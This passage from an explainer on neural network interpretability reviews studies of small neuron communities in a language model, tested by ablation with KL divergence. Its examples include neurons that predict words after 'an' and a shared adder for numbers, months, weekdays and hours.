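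$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The sum runs over all possible next words $w$. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes, and it has no upper limit. If the model gave "are" 90% and "is" 10%, and now gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. When the model was originally certain of a word, the divergence depends only on that word's new probability:

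| KL divergence | New probability of a word that had 100% |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

The tests apply to a chosen set of layers that contain members of the community:

- *Necessity:* remove the community's neurons in those layers. The divergence must be at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency:* remove all the other MLP neurons in those layers, keeping only the community and the "always on" neurons. The divergence must be at most 0.2.
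- *Layer necessity:* remove all the MLP neurons in those layers except the "always on" ones. The divergence must be at least 0.7.

The third test checks whether the prediction depends on the layer at all. If it doesn't, any group of neurons in that layer will look sufficient.

Shilov and colleagues ran the tests on another ten million prompts and tried many sets of layers for each community. For example, a community in six layers has 21 runs of neighbouring layers to try. Because each community has several chances to pass, the pass rate should be compared with a random baseline that has the same number of chances.

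### Six neurons and the word "an"

One community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an", so the next word should start with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues examined six of the community's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

A group can look reliable on the prompts it passed simply because those prompts were selected for passing. They therefore drew a separate sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them:

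| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's average probability was 0.57 before the removal, so removing the six neurons changed it greatly. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top word changed from "essential" to "crucial". The six neurons are also nearly enough on their own, since the last row removes almost all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers.

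Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything. A likely reason is that other neurons in these layers make words such as "crucial" more likely, and without the six, nothing counteracts them.

Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. This is a weak baseline, because most neurons have little influence on any given prediction. Removing six neurons that also had high attributions on these prompts, but came from different communities, would be a harder test.

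The community has the same effect in sentences about many different subjects, which is good evidence of reuse but weaker evidence that its neurons do nothing else. It rarely passed testing on prompts without "an", but it could have failed there because it was not sufficient, even if removing it still did harm. Removing the community on other kinds of prompt and measuring the divergence would settle this.

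### Spare neurons and critical ones

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the community had passed. They removed the rest of the MLP neurons in the six layers each time, again sparing the "always on" ones. Since each member is in a different layer, the table names them by layer:

| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
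| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Someone who removed these neurons one at a time, as in the image classifiers described earlier, would conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

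Another community, made up of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, lacks this redundancy. It helps the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt. When a text about malware had mentioned "Delta.exe", the model predicted "Delta" as the next word with certainty, but without these neurons its top prediction was "location". On 100 such prompts, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

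The copying community also shows that passing all three tests doesn't establish that every neuron belongs in the group. A group that contains one critical neuron can be necessary even if its other members do nothing, and adding idle neurons to a sufficient group usually leaves it sufficient. Only subset tests like these can establish that every member belongs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra neuron.

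### What the communities do and how much they cover

To see what kinds of function the communities have, Shilov and colleagues took the 5,281 communities at γ = 256 that passed on at least ten test prompts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted them into classes by comparing the predictions with and without each community:

| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of their prompts |
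|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | vocabulary about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | finishing a word that has been split | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | "an" before a vowel | 2.9% | 15.3% |
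| Other | no clear pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The labels may be wrong or too broad, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge. If they are roughly right, most communities are small groups of neurons with recurring but narrow functions, such as promoting or suppressing one expression. These functions are much narrower than a general detector for something like fur. Grammar communities are rare, but they come closer to a general detector. The average one covers about seven times as many prompts as the average community for a common phrase.

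Some calculation communities also work in several contexts. One group of 42 neurons supports explicit multiplication, prime factorisation and converting kilometres to miles. These tasks look different but need related arithmetic, so the group is a better example of reuse than one tied to a single phrase.

Overall, 10.3% of the test prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a community could explain by passing all three tests. The share falls as the requirements become stricter:

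| Maximum neurons in the community | Layers it must explain | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 | at least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 | at least 8 | 2.5% |

Even for these prompts, a group that is sufficient within one layer is not sufficient for the whole prediction, because the attention heads and the MLPs in all the other layers keep working normally.

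The remaining 90% of prompts are not evidence against small groups of neurons. Some predictions may survive removal of the tested layers, so no community could pass the test. Others may depend on many neurons, or on small groups that the graph failed to find. Testing more values of γ would add little, since 14 values covered 10.37% of prompts and the chosen six covered 10.28%.

### Selecting neurons by attribution or by activation

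Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search with one million prompts, selecting the top five neurons in each layer in different ways. This is the most direct evidence on whether activation alone can find groups with a causal role. They tested every set of communities on the same 852,263 prompts and counted the share explained by the best 10,000 communities:

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
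|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled communities* | *2.91%* |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

The shuffled communities are the attribution method's successful communities with neurons exchanged between them within each layer. This keeps each community's size, the layers it spans and how often each neuron appears, but breaks up the original groups.

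Communities built from attribution scores explained more than three times as many prompts as shuffled communities, so how the neurons were grouped mattered as well as which neurons they were. Communities built from activation scores did no better than shuffled ones. Standardising each activation against the neuron's usual range didn't help, so the problem isn't just that some neurons have large activations on every prompt.

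The activation-based communities may still be well grouped but made of neurons with little influence. The shuffled communities contain neurons already identified as influential through attribution, and one critical neuron can be enough for a group to pass. Shuffling the activation-based communities too, and comparing them with the originals, would show how much their grouping contributes.

Attribution estimates a neuron's effect on the model's next word, and the tests measure changes in the prediction of that word. The comparison therefore favours attribution for finding groups that control predictions, but it doesn't show which method is better at finding neurons that respond to the same feature.

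The experiment also did not test a full correlation graph of the kind Horta and colleagues built. The activation methods kept only the five most active neurons in each layer, while a correlation graph uses every neuron's activation on all the inputs. These methods would therefore miss two neurons that always vary together but never reach the top five, even though a correlation graph would link them strongly. Building a full graph would take a lot of computation, because the first 30 layers contain 430,080 neurons and about 92 billion pairs. The experiment is good evidence against grouping neurons by their largest activations, but it does not show how well grouping them by correlation would work.

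### How the removal tests could mislead

As in the image classifiers, some of the damage could come from the zeros themselves. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends instead replacing each activation with the neuron's average or its value on another prompt. This removes only the information that varies between the prompts used to calculate the replacement.

The choice of prompts used for averaging can determine the result. If we replaced the activations of the six "an" neurons with their averages over prompts ending in "an", they would stay close to normal, and the model would probably still choose a word starting with a vowel. If we used averages over all kinds of text instead, the neurons would lose the information that the last word was "an", and the model's predictions should get worse.

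Zeros and averages lead to the same conclusion on some tasks but not others. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found close agreement for operations that combine two strings of symbols, but not for operations on a single string. Arora and colleagues, who studied circuits for subject–verb agreement, reached the same overall conclusions with both methods. Shilov and colleagues report results only for zeros, so a check with averages would be valuable.

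Keeping only a few units can also give a good result for the wrong reason. In tests on attention heads, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found heads that preserved performance when all others were set to zero, yet removing those heads did comparatively little damage. Either other heads could replace them, or setting the others to zero had removed interference. Shilov and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring each community to be necessary as well as sufficient. A stricter test, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), would require the prediction to survive when each supposedly irrelevant neuron is set to any value it takes on ordinary text.

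The scores and removals also apply only to the last position of the prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 before the model reaches the equals sign, and this method can't find them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the same model trained to follow instructions and found that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position. The "an" community may be unusually easy to find because the word it depends on is always last.

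One alternative is to intervene at every position, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does for arithmetic. From the 17th layer onwards, it replaces the activations of all MLP neurons outside a proposed circuit with their averages at the matching positions. This requires prompts with a similar layout, which is much harder to arrange for ordinary text.

Shilov and colleagues report that the results are also sensitive to the text used to build the graph. Two neurons need at least five shared prompts to be linked, so rare behaviours may not appear in the graph, and frequent ones are easier to find. Like Louvain, the Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in only one community, though combining the six divisions allows some overlap.

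### Following effects from neuron to neuron

A community is a list of neurons and doesn't show how one affects another. An attribution graph can show this with directed edges, each of which estimates how much one neuron contributes to another's activation on a particular prompt. Arora and colleagues calculate each edge's weight by multiplying the first neuron's activation by the rate at which the second neuron's activation changes with it. They do this in a simplified version of the model, in which the non-linear parts act as fixed multipliers for that prompt.

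Their example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which needs two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes the names of capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. We would expect this if the Texas group supplies the answer to the first step.

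In a test on 50 questions of the same kind, changing the activation of one neuron from the group that promotes capitals was enough to switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron therefore has a similar role for many states, though all the questions followed one pattern.

*ADAG* groups the neurons in such graphs automatically. It counts two neurons as similar if they depend on the same words in the prompt and push the same possible answers up or down. This is a stricter condition than appearing together in a list of influential neurons. One neuron might respond to the name "Dallas" while another promotes "Austin", and both could appear in the list for every question about Dallas. Shilov and colleagues' graph would link them, while *ADAG* would tend to separate them.

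Many influential neurons are still hard to describe and don't clearly belong to such groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to group the nodes of 100 graphs for questions about capitals. The models could place only 21.6% of the MLP neurons in groups with a shared concept, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. In the neuron graph for a question about Burlington, there was no group for Vermont. Still, about 32 neurons per graph were placed in groups, slightly more than the 27 transcoder features.

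### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

The most detailed case of reuse in this model comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave it sums such as "6+8=" and asked it questions such as what month is six months after August and what time it will be in four hours. To answer the month question, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. It reuses addition here, although it could in principle have a separate method for months, such as moving around a cycle of 12.

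To find where this happens, they learned a small set of directions in the model's activations for each task. Copying the values along these directions from one prompt to another changed the answer predictably. They then looked in the layer they number 18 for neurons whose output pointed largely along these directions. A neuron qualified if its alignment was above 0.4, on a scale where 1 is complete alignment and a random direction would score about 0.06.

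This gave 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the other three tasks, except one hours neuron, were among the 28 addition neurons. If the 16 months neurons had been chosen at random from the layer, we would expect only about 0.03 of them to be among those 28.

Feucht and colleagues then intervened on the 28 neurons. The table gives accuracy for questions that add no more than one full cycle, such as 12 months:

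| Task | Normal | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in the layer set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Setting 28 neurons to zero did far more damage than setting the layer's other 14,308 to zero. General disruption can't easily explain this, since zeroing the others changes about 500 times as many neurons. Without the 28, accuracy was still well above chance, so other parts of the model must also help with the answer.

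Each neuron responds to sums in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, rather than detecting one particular sum. A neuron with a cycle of 10, for example, responds in the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Together the neurons identify the sum, much as we can identify a number below 100 from its last digit and its position within a wider range. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting only those two to zero shifted the model's probability towards neighbouring answers, such as one month too early or too late.

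Zero is also a more reasonable replacement value than usual here, because the activations cycle between positive and negative. Reversing their signs, which supplies false information, was more harmful than setting them to zero and reduced accuracy on addition to 3.0%.

A correlation graph might not reveal this group. Two neurons with different cycles can have a correlation near zero even though the model needs both to identify the sum. Neurons with the same cycle but opposite signs would correlate negatively, and a graph that keeps only positive correlations would separate them.

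Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the tasks share a calculation as well as neurons. They copied activations along the learned directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they instead copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across all such cases, more than 60% of its answers were the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none were months. This is much stronger evidence of reuse than an overlap between lists of neurons, because the result of one task can replace the result of another.

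Csordás and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, seemed to learn a separate adder for each pair of numbers. One possible reason is that Llama's attention heads bring both numbers to the last position before the addition. That would solve the routing problem, since months and ordinary numbers could reach the same neurons in a similar form.

The evidence for the 28 neurons depends somewhat on the wording of the question. The neurons also mattered in most rephrased questions, but keeping only these neurons in the layer reduced accuracy from 39.5% to 20.3% on a question about the time of a flight, about as much as removing them did. The experiments cover only one model and only addition, so questions such as "What month is four months before July?" might use other neurons. The experiments also don't show what the 28 neurons do in text without arithmetic.

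Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their attribution score. They ranked the neurons in the same layer by this score, using 256 prompts for each task, and took the top 40. The lists contained 17 of the 28 addition neurons, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. A random list of 40 would usually contain none.

This supports the score but not the whole method, because the prompts were all arithmetic problems. The search through ordinary text found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, but Shilov and colleagues don't report how many of these are among the 28. Three researchers worked on both studies, so a test by another group on a different model would be stronger evidence than this agreement.
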